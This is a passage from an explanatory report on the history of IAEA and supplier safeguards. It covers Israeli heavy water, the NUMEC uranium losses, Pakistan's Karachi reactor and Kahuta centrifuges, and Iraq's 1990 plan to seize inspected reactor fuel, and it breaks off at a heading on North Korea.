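In April 1988 Israel offered, as a compromise, to let Norwegian officials look at about nine tonnes of heavy water, away from Dimona and without access to any plutonium. Israel said these nine tonnes were all that remained of the 21 it had bought, and that it had lost the rest in operation.

Milhollin disputed the figure in *Norway's Heavy Water Scandals* (Aftenposten, 1988). A loss of 12 tonnes since 1963 is more than 2% a year, and he put the normal rate for such reactors at 0.5–1%. Even at 1%, Israel should have had about 16 tonnes left. According to Freytag, a Norwegian nuclear scientist confirmed at the time of the buy-back that losses on this scale could happen. But Israel's figures are inconsistent, because in 1990 it said 10.5 tonnes remained, more than it had reported two years earlier.

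Negotiators initialed the compromise in June 1988. It failed after Kåre Willoch, a former prime minister who chaired the parliament's foreign relations committee, said it was impossible for Norway to give up its right to inspect. Two years later Norway agreed to buy back the 10.5 tonnes of heavy water, which ended that right, though it could not be sure that the water it received was Norwegian. Israel never allowed inspection of the plutonium.

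Israel's explanation that it lost the missing water in operation is strong evidence that the water went to Dimona. Israel could only have lost it that way by putting it into a reactor, and Dimona was the only one in the country that used heavy water by the tonne. The Wisconsin Project says that Israel also privately admitted using the water there. Israel has not acknowledged having a bomb, so the evidence that Dimona's plutonium went into weapons comes from Vanunu's account and American intelligence. If both are right, this was diversion under the IAEA's broad 1961 definition but not under its narrow 2001 one, as at CIRUS.

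### American supplies under inspection

The United States sent Israel 3.9 tonnes of heavy water in 1963. According to JTA's *U.S. Agrees to Provide Israel with Heavy Water for Research Project*, it was for a research project at the Technion, a university in Haifa, and would be regularly inspected. Milhollin suspected that it went to Dimona. American shipping records gave the destination as "RTSG", a code that a 1977 list of nuclear sites assigned to Dimona. But a later list assigned that code to the Technion, so a mistake in the 1977 list would explain the records equally well.

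Israel says it never used the American water. Inspectors could not confirm this, because the IAEA hardly inspected heavy water before the late 1970s and did not test it for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that builds up in heavy water inside a reactor. Israel had good reason to keep the American water out of Dimona. It already had enough Norwegian water to start the reactor, and according to Milhollin, American and IAEA officials insisted on seeing all the plutonium from any reactor that used even a small amount of controlled heavy water.

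The American-supplied reactor at Soreq came under IAEA safeguards in the mid-1960s, and nobody has shown that Israel misused it. It was too small to make much plutonium anyway. A reactor of Dimona's official power, 24 megawatts, could make about 8 kg of plutonium a year. Soreq had a power of one megawatt, so even at Dimona's rate per megawatt it would have needed 24 years to make that much.

Soreq was more useful to Israel as cover for Dimona. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told an American diplomat about plans for an "experimental" reactor, and US intelligence assumed he meant Soreq. Cohen and Burr write that Israel's planners intended the small American project to help conceal the large French one. The Americans took two more years to discover Dimona.

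### Norwegian water in other countries

France bought much more Norwegian heavy water than Israel did, taking more than 140 tonnes by the late 1960s. A Norwegian spokesman told Milhollin that Norway had obtained neither inspection rights nor a general promise of peaceful use. France also bought 168 tonnes from the United States, which obtained both. Milhollin calculates that the American water was enough for nearly all of France's civilian needs, which left the Norwegian water free for two reactors that made tritium for hydrogen bombs. France declined to comment. If the calculation is right, France could expand its arsenal without breaking its promises to the United States. It had begun to build that arsenal before these reactors started.

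Norway's later losses involved middlemen. In 1983 Norsk Hydro sold 15 tonnes of heavy water to Rohstoff-Einfuhr, a Düsseldorf company, with a German certificate promising that the water would stay in Germany. After the plane was loaded in Oslo, the pilot filed a new flight plan for Basel instead of Frankfurt, and Norwegian controllers approved it. In Basel the plane took on another 6.6 tonnes and left the same day for Bombay, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Germany's Heavy Water Laundry* (2017). Milhollin had written in 1988 that this extra cargo must also be Norwegian, but the later account traces it to the Soviet Union. Norsk Hydro says it learned of the detour from the press in 1988.

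A Norwegian prosecutor confirmed that the 15 tonnes "ended up in Bombay" but did not know what India had used them for (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1988). There is less evidence about where another 12.5 tonnes went, which Norway sold to Romania in 1986 for power reactors that had not yet started. Early reports said that Romania had resold the water to Israel, but Romania denied it. The Wisconsin Project and Norwegian investigators later pointed to India as the destination.

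India denied receiving either shipment. The chairman of its Atomic Energy Commission, P. K. Iyengar, called the charge absurd because India had a surplus of 500 tonnes, according to Down To Earth's *Absurd charge*. A surplus in the early 1990s is weak evidence of what India needed in 1983, and the flight records and the prosecutor's statement are better evidence for the German shipment. Iyengar also asked, fairly, why nobody had inspected the water in Germany and Romania. Both were NPT members, and Milhollin explains that inspectors in such countries counted the plutonium but ignored the heavy water, on the assumption that any plutonium it produced would show up in the accounts. A broker could therefore send the water abroad without inspectors noticing.

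Norway announced an end to heavy water exports after a television documentary about them in November 1988. The new law allowed only tiny amounts to be exported for research, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989). The Wisconsin Project credits its own campaign for the decision, while WordDisk's *Arild Aspøy* gives much of the credit to Norwegian journalists who had exposed the German and Romanian deals. The decision cost little because Norsk Hydro was by then making only two to four tonnes a year and had no other major orders. Some exports continued, and Ny Tid, a Norwegian newspaper, found that heavy water worth almost 70 million kroner left Norway between 1988 and 2004.

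### The missing uranium at NUMEC

Israel may also have obtained bomb material from the United States. In 1965 the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which processed HEU for the US government in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for about 100 kg of it. If Israel took this uranium, that was theft from a US plant rather than diversion of an export. Israel had made no promise about the material, and no supplier safeguards covered it.

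Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, considers the theft proven beyond a reasonable doubt. He points out in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored* (2013) that the plant lost more than 2% of the HEU it processed in the ten years to 1968, but less than 0.2% in the next ten. The company's managers had close ties to Israel. In September 1968 four Israelis visited the plant, supposedly to discuss small power sources, and three of them gave false affiliations. One was Rafael Eitan, a senior intelligence officer who had led the team that captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. The CIA reportedly found traces of HEU in Israel that matched the output of the enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio.

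Others think the uranium never left the building. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in *The Samson Option* that workers recovered the missing 100 kg when they dismantled the plant. They did recover 95 kg and estimated that another 31 kg remained in the concrete. Gilinsky replies that the plant's unexplained losses between 1957 and 1978 came to 463 kg, which leaves 337 kg missing after subtracting both amounts.

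His reply refutes the claim that the dismantling solved the case, but it does not show that anyone stole the rest. Unexplained losses were common in the industry, and poor bookkeeping under the first management could account for much of the difference between the two decades. The 1968 visit is suspicious, but it came three years after the first 100 kg went missing. The reported traces from Israel would be much stronger evidence, but the basic documents remain classified.

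## Pakistan: an inspected reactor and uninspected centrifuges

Pakistan bought a power reactor from Canada and kept it under IAEA inspection for half a century, and nobody has shown that it used plutonium from the reactor for weapons. It first produced bomb material at Kahuta, in an enrichment plant based on stolen designs and equipped by Western companies. Inspectors had no right to visit the plant. This makes Pakistan the clearest case of displacement, a shift from a controlled route to an uncontrolled one.

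### The Karachi reactor

Pakistan approached Canada in February 1961, seven months after the CIRUS reactor had started in India. Pakistan's atomic energy chief wanted a similar research reactor, according to *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)* (Mian, 2000). Instead, in May 1965, Canadian General Electric agreed to build a 137-megawatt power plant near Karachi, of the same heavy-water type as the Canadian reactors in Rajasthan. Canada financed it with cheap loans, half of them at 0.75% interest over 40 years.

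The terms were much stricter than those for CIRUS. In December 1965 Pakistan promised to use the reactor's plutonium only for peaceful purposes, and in October 1969 the two governments agreed with the IAEA on inspections, almost two years before the reactor started. The inspections mattered because in normal operation the reactor could make about 24 kg of plutonium a year (Spector, *Nuclear Proliferation Today*, 1984), three times the IAEA's significant quantity.

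Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided to seek nuclear weapons in January 1972, weeks after India defeated Pakistan in the war that created Bangladesh. He announced the decision to leading scientists at a meeting in Multan. American experts quoted in *Pakistan* (Willis, 1981) thought the decision had been more gradual. Pakistan had not joined the NPT, so it was free to build a bomb as long as it did not use the inspected supplies.

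After India's 1974 test, Canada asked Pakistan to renounce all nuclear explosives and to let Canada decide whether the Karachi reactor's fuel could be reprocessed. The talks failed. In December 1976 Canada began allowing new nuclear exports only to countries that had ratified the NPT or accepted inspection of their whole nuclear program. Pakistan refused, and Canada stopped sending fuel, spare parts and technical help. The reactor's availability, roughly the share of its maximum output that it could deliver, fell from 53% in 1974 to less than 3% in 1979, according to Mian's figures.

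### When the IAEA could not rule out diversion

The Canadian cut-off inadvertently made the reactor harder to inspect. While all the fuel came from Canada, inspectors knew how many bundles had arrived and could check that each was in storage, in the reactor or in the spent-fuel pond. Pakistan then learned to make its own fuel and began loading it in July 1980, according to Salim, Ahmed and Butt in *Experience in the Manufacture and Performance of CANDU Fuel for KANUPP*. It did not let the IAEA monitor the fuel factory. Operators could now, in principle, load undeclared bundles while the reactor was running and remove them for their plutonium, and the inspectors' accounts would still balance.

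The IAEA already had cameras at Karachi, which photographed the spent-fuel pond every eight to ten minutes. It now asked for more cameras, including some where operators serviced the refueling machine, more frequent visits, and automatic counters for bundles going in and out. Willis reported that Pakistani officials asked why the agency was singling them out when India also made its own fuel. They also refused to let film leave the country, saying it might reveal industrial secrets.

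The Christian Science Monitor's *US thinks Pakistan using A-power fuel for weapons* (1981) reported that American officials spoke of frequent failures of the surveillance equipment and problems in accounting for spent fuel. The equipment failures may have been innocent, since the reactor stands on a hot, humid coast and Pakistan agreed to have the cameras treated against moisture. An Indian diplomat told the paper that India had evidence of fuel spending only short periods in the reactor, which would suit weapons production. India was not a neutral source, and the head of Pakistan's program denied the claim.

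In September 1981 the IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, told his board that he could no longer guarantee the reliability of inspections in some countries. He did not name them, but people at the meeting told Willis that everyone knew he mainly meant Pakistan. Spector, who dates the warning to October, calls it the first such finding in the agency's history. An American official told the Senate that the agency could detect a diversion in Pakistan, but only with new cameras and more frequent visits, according to Ruby (1981), in *Diversion of nuclear fuel for arms may go undetected, U.S. admits*.

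Pakistan agreed to most of the new equipment in November 1982, and by March 1983 the IAEA considered the reactor properly safeguarded again. *The Annual Report for 1982* (IAEA, 1983) states that the agency had found no sign that anyone had diverted a significant amount of safeguarded material, in 1982 or in earlier years. It also mentions two cases in which the agency could not draw a conclusion. It does not name the plants, but one was almost certainly Karachi.

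The new equipment could not show what had happened between 1980 and early 1983. Spector thinks Pakistan could have diverted enough plutonium for one or two bombs at most, if it diverted any, because the reactor ran only intermittently and the fuel factory reportedly produced very little. Mian's figures support this. If the reactor made 24 kg of plutonium in a year like 1974, its best, it would have made only about 8 kg in 1981 and 3 kg in 1982. Some of that would have been in Canadian fuel that inspectors had already counted. Pakistan would also have needed to separate the plutonium, and Spector knew of no reprocessing at its two reprocessing plants, which were unfinished or idle.

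The Wilson Center's summary of the CIA's *Warning Report-Nuclear Proliferation* (1981) seems to suggest otherwise, because it refers to an IAEA report that Pakistan had diverted plutonium from Karachi. The IAEA's own annual report contradicts this, and the summary may have misreported a warning about possible diversion as a finding that it had occurred.

### The canceled French plant

Pakistan needed a reprocessing plant to use Karachi's plutonium in weapons. In October 1974 the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN) agreed to build one at Chashma that could process 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Spector notes that this was more than five times what Karachi discharged in a year. But the CIA judged in 1978 that the plant was the right size if Pakistan ran the reactor to make as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible. Karachi would then have discharged much more fuel, because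 making weapons-grade plutonium requires frequent refueling.

France required inspections, and the IAEA's board approved an agreement for them in February 1976, with the United States voting in favor. The inspections would cover the Chashma plant and any other plant that Pakistan built with the same basic process in the next 20 years. But even an inspected plant would have given Pakistan a stock of separated plutonium.

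The United States therefore tried to stop the sale altogether. In August 1976 Kissinger offered Bhutto 100 attack aircraft to give up the plant, and Bhutto refused. The United States cut off aid in September 1977. France then proposed changing the design so the plant would produce a uranium-plutonium mixture that could not be used directly in a weapon. General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto that July, rejected the change. His refusal convinced the French that he wanted a bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). Pakistan announced the cancellation of the sale on 23 August 1978.

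Pakistan kept the blueprints, and SGN staff helped with construction until late 1979, but Spector found little progress after that. Pakistan also had a smaller reprocessing plant near Rawalpindi, the New Labs, built with help from SGN and a Belgian company. The New Labs could reportedly separate 10–20 kg of plutonium a year and were not under inspection. But both of Pakistan's reactors, including the one at Karachi, were inspected, which limited its use of the New Labs because it had no spent fuel that it could legally process there.

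The CIA put too much weight on the French contract. On 26 April 1978 it estimated that if the deal collapsed, the odds of a Pakistani explosives program would "sharply diminish", and that even a crude device was "probably many years away". Pakistan had enriched uranium for the first time three weeks earlier, on 4 April. Late that year, American diplomats wanted IAEA inspectors to be especially alert in Pakistan, and a State Department cable singled out the Karachi reactor, one of the few places the inspectors could visit.

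### Designs and parts from Europe

The centrifuge designs came from Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined one of its Dutch contractors in May 1972 and visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week (Laufer 2005, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*). In September 1974, four months after India's test, he wrote to Bhutto to offer his services. Late that year he spent 16 unsupervised days translating German centrifuge designs.

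NonPro Archive's *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file, puts much of the blame on the Dutch. Because of a misunderstanding, Khan received secret documents that his clearance did not cover, and he was allowed to take papers home to translate. Officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge designs, but the vetting was not meant to identify people who might help another country get the bomb. His employer moved him to other work in October 1975, and in December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

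Pakistan had begun buying parts that August, before Khan left. The table shows some of the main purchases described by Spector.

| Seller | Goods |
|---|---|
| Vakuum Apparat Technik, Switzerland | High-vacuum valves |
| CORA Engineering, Switzerland | A unit for handling uranium gas, so large that it took three transport planes to deliver |
| Emerson Electric, Britain | More than 60 inverters, which control the centrifuge motors |
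| Van Doorne Transmissie, Netherlands | 6,500 hardened steel tubes (6,200 in the British file) |
| CES Kalthof, West Germany | A plant to make the uranium gas that centrifuges need |

The West German government said the Kalthof export was illegal. The other four sales were arguably allowed, because the goods were not on the list of items that the main suppliers had agreed to export only under inspection. Switzerland said it therefore had no legal power to stop its companies. Some of the goods also had ordinary uses. Textile factories, for example, used inverters. Safeguards did not cover such parts, so inspectors had no right to ask where Swiss valves had gone.

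Senior Pakistani nuclear officials have admitted buying through offshore companies under a civilian cover, according to exportcontrols.info. British customs officials did not notice a suspicious pattern of purchases until 1978, when Britain and the United States began secretly urging other governments to block them. By January 1979, American intelligence thought Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical technology, and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" the program. The United States still had some success with Switzerland. It withheld permission for the Swiss to send spent fuel abroad for reprocessing, and by the end of 1980 they had promised to examine exports for the enrichment plant much more closely.

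Pakistan also needed uranium that was not under inspection. It bought some from Niger, but under an agreement with the IAEA it could use that uranium only in inspected facilities. Libya also bought uranium from Niger and reportedly passed as much as 100 tonnes to Pakistan. Niger seems to have assumed that Libya's uranium was under inspection because Libya had joined the NPT, but Libya had not yet concluded the safeguards agreement that the treaty required. China gave Pakistan uranium already converted to gas for centrifuges in return for help with China's own enrichment, according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009).

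No safeguards agreement covered Kahuta or its uranium, so the IAEA's definitions of diversion do not apply to what Pakistan did there.

### From decision to capability

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 1972 | Bhutto decides to seek nuclear weapons |
| August 1975 | Pakistan starts buying centrifuge parts in Europe |
| July 1976 | Khan gets his own laboratory, independent of the atomic energy commission |
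| April 1978 | Pakistan enriches uranium for the first time |
| August 1978 | Pakistan announces that France has canceled the reprocessing plant |
| Mid-1980s | Pakistan has enough HEU for a weapon |
| May 1998 | Pakistan tests nuclear weapons, two weeks after India |

Pakistan therefore first enriched uranium about six years after the decision, and had produced enough for a bomb after about 13. The date of the tests is a poor guide to when it could have built one. Scholars usually treat Pakistan as a covert nuclear power from 1990, but Fair argues in *Pakistan's Nuclear Program* that it may have become one as early as 1979. That seems too early if a nuclear power must have a usable weapon, since Laufer estimates that Pakistan first had enough HEU for one in the mid-1980s.

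American policy gave Pakistan some room to continue its centrifuge program. The United States cut off aid over Kahuta in April 1979, but it wanted Pakistan as an ally after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. In 1981 it agreed to a six-year, $3.2 billion aid package, which it threatened to end if Pakistan tested a weapon.

Pakistan's purchases for enrichment began three years before France cancelled its help with reprocessing, so Pakistan was already working on both the uranium and plutonium routes. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* suggests that Pakistan may have concentrated on enrichment after American pressure had blocked help with reprocessing. Controls on the plutonium route did not create the enrichment program, though they made it more important.

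Pakistan later returned to plutonium without a foreign supplier's safeguards. In the 1980s it began building a heavy-water reactor at Khushab, in Punjab, which started up in 1998 and which the IAEA has never inspected. At roughly 50 megawatts, the reactor is close in size to the research reactor Pakistan had wanted from Canada in 1961. It supplied the uninspected spent fuel that the New Labs had lacked, and Pakistan later built three more reactors at the site. The Karachi reactor remained under safeguards and shut down in August 2021, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan*.

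## Iraq: the 1990 plan to seize inspected reactor fuel

In August 1990 Iraq's leaders ordered their scientists to make a nuclear weapon from the HEU in reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection. Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991, before the scientists had extracted any uranium. Unlike Pakistan, Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards. But inspectors did not learn of the plan until 1995, and they missed a much larger secret program to enrich uranium until 1991.

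### The fuel Iraq held

France supplied the small Tammuz-2 research reactor and its fuel to Tuwaitha, a large nuclear center near Baghdad, and the Soviet Union supplied the IRT-5000 research reactor there and its fuel. France had also supplied a larger reactor, Osirak, which Israel bombed in June 1981 before it could start.

*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) gives the most detailed account of the plan. Albright took part in the inspections. His list of the fuel that Iraq said it had planned to use, reproduced by exportcontrols.info, gives the amount of uranium in the fuel before it went into a reactor. The last column is calculated from the mass and the enrichment.

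| Fuel | Enrichment | Elements | Uranium | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, fresh | 93% | 1 | 0.4 kg | 0.4 kg |
| French, lightly used | 93% | 38 | 11.9 kg | 11.0 kg |
| Soviet, fresh | 80% | 68 | 13.7 kg | 11.0 kg |
| Soviet, heavily used | 80% | 68 | 13.5 kg | 10.8 kg |
| All HEU | 84% on average | 175 | 39.5 kg | 33.2 kg |
| Soviet, heavily used | 10% | 69 | 87.8 kg | 8.8 kg |

Iraq's HEU originally contained about 33 kg of uranium-235, a third more than one significant quantity (25 kg). By 1990 the reactors had burned some of it. The fresh and lightly used fuel alone held about 22 kg, so the total was between 22 and 33 kg, or roughly one significant quantity. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* says Iraq could have recovered about 25 kg of HEU, which is slightly less than a significant quantity because not all of the HEU was uranium-235.

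The Federation of American Scientists page *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, which cites an IAEA document of April 1992, gives different figures. It includes ten fresh Soviet fuel assemblies, enriched to 36% and containing 1.27 kg of uranium-235, which Albright does not list. It also lists the used fuel as containing 35.58 kg of uranium-235 and enriched to 93%, although much of that fuel was Soviet and had never been enriched that far.

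Albright's figures fit the later record better. The IAEA's *The Implementation of Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1993) reports that all the fresh HEU known to be in Iraq contained 11.3 kg of uranium-235. That total matches his list and is too low to include the 36% fuel as well. According to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1995), Russia later reprocessed the used fuel and diluted it to slightly below 20% enrichment, producing 141 kg of uranium. That uranium therefore contained at most 28 kg of uranium-235. Albright's figures imply that the used fuel held about 31 kg before the reactors burned some of it, which is closer to 28 kg than the figure of 35.58 kg is.

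### The order and the timetable

The order came from General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, whose ministry ran the weapons program. Kamel wanted a weapon within six months. Albright dates the order to mid-August 1990, shortly after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraqi officials said the project itself began in September, according to the IAEA's *Huitième rapport du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1995).

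Iraq had planned to finish its first weapon in 1991. Its designers were only about a year behind schedule, but its enrichment plants were still years from producing enough HEU. Iraq could hope to come close to its original date only by taking uranium that someone else had enriched, and the inspected fuel would supply it.

The IAEA inspected Tuwaitha twice a year. To delay detection as long as possible, Iraq planned to start extracting the uranium right after the November 1990 inspection and finish before the next one, six months later. The scientists missed the starting date. According to exportcontrols.info, they had the equipment ready on the eve of the bombing, which began on 17 January 1991, and had already cut the ends off one fresh French fuel element. Iraqi officials told the IAEA that the equipment was not ready until the end of January, which is hard to believe because the bombing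 had wrecked much of the site by then.

Estimates of when Iraq would have had a weapon vary by more than a year. Several inspectors thought Iraq could have finished one by the end of 1991, or perhaps by the middle of that year, if it had solved its remaining technical problems. Iraqi scientists estimated the end of 1992 at the earliest, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996). The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the UN General Assembly it was uncertain whether Iraq could have built a weapon at all. The IAEA's inspection team concluded that Iraq could not have met Kamel's six-month deadline, according to exportcontrols.info. But FAS cites several experts familiar with the inspections who thought a crash effort with the inspected HEU could probably have produced a workable device in 6 to 24 months.

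### What twice-yearly inspections could catch

The Iraqis planned to process one fuel element a day, starting with the fresh and lightly used fuel. If the bombing had not stopped them and they had kept to that pace, the dates would have been roughly as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1990 | Routine inspection due, with the fuel still untouched |
| 17 January 1991 | Equipment ready |
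| Early May 1991 | Iraq finishes the fresh and lightly used fuel, with about 22 kg of uranium-235 |
| May 1991 | Next routine inspection due |
| July 1991 | Iraq finishes the rest of the HEU |

The November inspection could not have exposed the plan, because Iraq had not yet done anything to the fuel. The May inspection almost certainly would have, because inspectors counting the fuel elements would have noticed that more than a hundred were missing. But by then Iraq would already have extracted the best of its uranium, and the IAEA's report would have reached governments too late to prevent this. If the scientists had been ready in November, as planned, they could have extracted all the HEU by May.

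Monthly visits would have exposed the work in February, when Iraq would have processed about 30 fuel elements. But the IAEA's one-month detection goal might not have required monthly visits, because Iraq's fresh fuel contained less than half a significant quantity. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and HEU should be about one-eighth of the agency's figures. By that standard, the fresh fuel alone contained more than three significant quantities.

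More frequent inspections also help only while the government lets inspectors in. Iraq could have refused them entry, or delayed them and blamed the war. A refusal would have been a warning, but inspectors could not have checked how much of the fuel was left.

### How inspectors accounted for the fuel

After the war, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers in Iraq than it had under the safeguards agreement. Resolution 687, passed in April 1991, required Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and hand it over. Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April, denied having any, even though the IAEA had been inspecting its highly enriched uranium for years.

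Inspectors arrived on 14 May and soon found most of the inspected material. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that Iraq had moved the irradiated HEU out of Tuwaitha at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. Iraqi staff showed the inspectors the pits and helped with the measurements. The inspectors accounted for all the fuel and confirmed that Iraq had not used any of the HEU.

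Under the IAEA's narrow 2001 definition, secretly moving the fuel was closer to diversion than the weapon plan was. Iraq had an innocent reason to move the fuel, which was to protect it from bombs, but exportcontrols.info treats the move as partial evidence that Iraq hoped to resume the plan after the war.

The fresh Soviet fuel left Iraq in November 1991. The used fuel took longer to remove because it was highly radioactive. A Russian-American team under IAEA supervision began the work only in October 1993, and the last of the fuel left in 1994.

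By then inspectors had been working in Iraq for three years and still did not know about the plan. In April 1995 the IAEA told the Security Council it was confident that "the scope of the past programme is well understood". On 8 August Kamel fled to Jordan. Iraq, apparently afraid of what he would reveal, invited the IAEA to Baghdad, described the plan to seize the fuel and blamed him for concealing it. It also led the inspectors to a farm that it said belonged to his family, where they collected about 689,000 pages of documents, most of them on the nuclear program.

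The account of the plan rests largely on what Iraqi officials chose to say after Kamel defected, though they supported it with documents. They had little reason to invent a breach of their own safeguards agreement, but they had a motive to blame Kamel, so their claim that the plan was his idea is less reliable than the timetable.

### The secret enrichment program

Seizing the fuel was a shortcut for a program that Iraq had been building in secret for most of a decade. Iraqi scientists had studied enrichment before Israel bombed Osirak, but the leadership decided to pursue it only afterwards. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who led the work, told inspectors that Iraq could not have carried out the program without the attack. Osirak would have been under inspection, and Albright writes that after losing it, Iraq decided to keep any uninspected work in the "utmost secrecy".

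Iraq tried at least five methods of uranium enrichment, at a cost of more than $1 billion. Its main method separated uranium isotopes with large magnets, as the United States had done in the Second World War. The method was expensive and inefficient, but Iraq could make much of the equipment itself, and the main items were not on export control lists. Iraq built a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to produce 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, and was building a copy at Ash Sharqat. German experts also helped it develop centrifuges. By the time of the Gulf War, Iraq had produced virtually no highly enriched uranium. Albright estimates that without the war it could have had enough for a first weapon by 1995 and for almost 20 by the end of the century.

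Some of this work took place near buildings that inspectors regularly visited. Thorne writes that the inspected areas at Tuwaitha occupied "not much more than a quarter of the site". Demetrius Perricos led the first postwar inspection. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the American government laboratory PNNL, he recalls that Iraqi escorts had taken earlier inspectors to only two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 meters high, built to protect against air attack, blocked the view. In 1991 Perricos's team found a large development area there that no inspector had visited.

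Iraq never carried out its plan for the HEU, but it had already misused the inspected, Soviet-supplied IRT-5000 reactor. It secretly irradiated its own uranium fuel there and separated 2.7 grams of plutonium from it, in breach of its safeguards agreement. That was about 1/3,000 of a significant quantity, too little to be a step toward a stockpile, but the work gave Iraq practice. Inspectors learned of it only when Iraq admitted it in July 1991.

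Traditional safeguards could not be expected to find the enrichment plants, because Iraq had declared neither the plants nor nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium. Some of that uranium came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that looking for misuse of declared material addressed only part of the problem, "and probably not the most important part". The IAEA had the right to request a special inspection of an undeclared site if it had reason to suspect nuclear work there. But before the war it had only press speculation as evidence, and its member states had not given it the political support or money to search for hidden plants.

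Even with the powers of Resolution 687, inspectors needed help and some luck. Iraq said that Tarmiya made transformers, but Perricos's team noticed that the site used far too much electricity for that. A veteran of the American wartime enrichment program looked at their photographs and recognized the layout. Satellite or aerial pictures then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors had left. The next team tracked the discs to a military camp, where two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Other inspectors caught up with the convoy and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. The discs were magnets for the enrichment machines. On 7 July 1991 Iraq admitted to the enrichment program.

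### Did the safeguards hold until the war?

Iraq left the HEU under inspection throughout the 1980s, even though it wanted a bomb and was spending heavily to make its own HEU. That suggests safeguards worked for about a decade and failed only in an emergency. By the autumn of 1990 Iraq was under an embargo and faced a possible attack, so it had much less to lose if inspectors caught it.

Some evidence suggests that Iraq had not planned all along to take the fuel. The IAEA noted that the missile Iraq was developing to carry its first weapons would not have been ready until 1993. If Iraq had always meant to use the inspected fuel for a weapon in 1991, it should have started on a quicker alternative to that missile years earlier, but it seems to have done so only in August or September 1990. The IAEA took this as a sign that the plan for the fuel was separate from the long-term program. Albright,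 however, thinks Iraq may have kept the option open from the beginning, though he acknowledges that no documents show this.

But Iraq had little use for the fuel before 1990. It formally decided to build weapons only in 1988 and was still working on a design when it invaded Kuwait. The fuel was enough for one weapon, or possibly two, and Iraq wanted a small arsenal. Taking the fuel early would have drawn attention to the secret program before Iraq could use the uranium. Fear of inspectors may have helped hold Iraq back, but these reasons would have been enough without it.

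Iraq seems to have left the inspected fuel alone for reasons other than its safeguards commitments. It first prepared to take the fuel when it had both an urgent motive and a weapon design nearing completion. Blix told the Security Council that the fuel "was not left as it was out of respect for legal commitments". The safeguards still had some effect, because Iraq timed the work to avoid detection. But it needed to hide the work for only a few months, and it knew when the inspectors would come.

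The allied bombing of Tuwaitha stopped the plan, but the allies did not know about the plan and were not enforcing safeguards. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it might well have left the fuel alone and made its first weapon from uranium enriched at Tarmiya, and inspectors would have continued to find all the supplied HEU accounted for.

The suppliers could have reduced the risk at the start. The Soviet reactor had also run on fuel enriched to only 10%, which Iraq could not have used in a weapon without enriching it much further. Using only this fuel might have made the reactor less useful for research, but inspectors would have had much less to guard. Taking back used HEU would also have reduced the risk.

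### How Iraq led to the Additional Protocol

Blix concluded from the discovery of the enrichment program that the IAEA needed more information, freer access to sites, and early support from the Security Council when a state resisted. The agency could get some of this without new legal powers. It set up voluntary reporting of relevant exports and imports and began collecting environmental samples. It tested sampling early on in Iraq, where by November 1992 inspectors had taken more than 550 water and sediment samples from 52 places along the Tigris, the Euphrates and their tributaries to look for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

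In 1993 the agency combined these measures in a reform program called "93+2", which it hoped to complete in two years. Wider access was harder to obtain because, as OTA pointed out, governments had agreed to specific inspections and might refuse anything beyond them. Member states therefore negotiated the Additional Protocol of 1997 as a voluntary agreement. Besides Iraq, NTI cites North Korea's hidden reprocessing facility as a reason for the protocol, and PNNL adds the agency's experience in South Africa.

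The protocol would have made the secret work at Tuwaitha much harder to hide. A state that accepts it must describe every building on the site of an inspected facility, and inspectors can ask to visit any of them. The state must also report its uranium production, which Iraq had concealed at a fertilizer plant. Work at Tarmiya would have been easier to hide than work at Tuwaitha, because Tarmiya was a separate site and inspectors would still have needed a reason to go there. Iraq ratified the protocol in 2012, nine years after the fall of Saddam Hussein.

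The protocol would have made little difference to the 1990 plan. Inspectors already knew where the HEU was and how much there was. They could have shortened Iraq's opportunity to seize it by visiting more often, but the only reliable way to end that opportunity was to remove the HEU from the country, as the IAEA did after the war.

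## North Korea and Iran: nuclear material after inspectors lose access

North Korea and Iran both joined the NPT and let IAEA inspectors count their nuclear material, but the inspectors later lost access to it. North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and then extracted plutonium from spent fuel they had been monitoring. In Iran, inspectors have been unable to check a large stock of highly enriched uranium since June 2025, and nobody outside the country knows for certain what has happened to it. Most of this material was not supplied from abroad, so we can learn little about supplier safeguards from either case unless we separate what each country bought from what it made.

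### North Korea's two reactors

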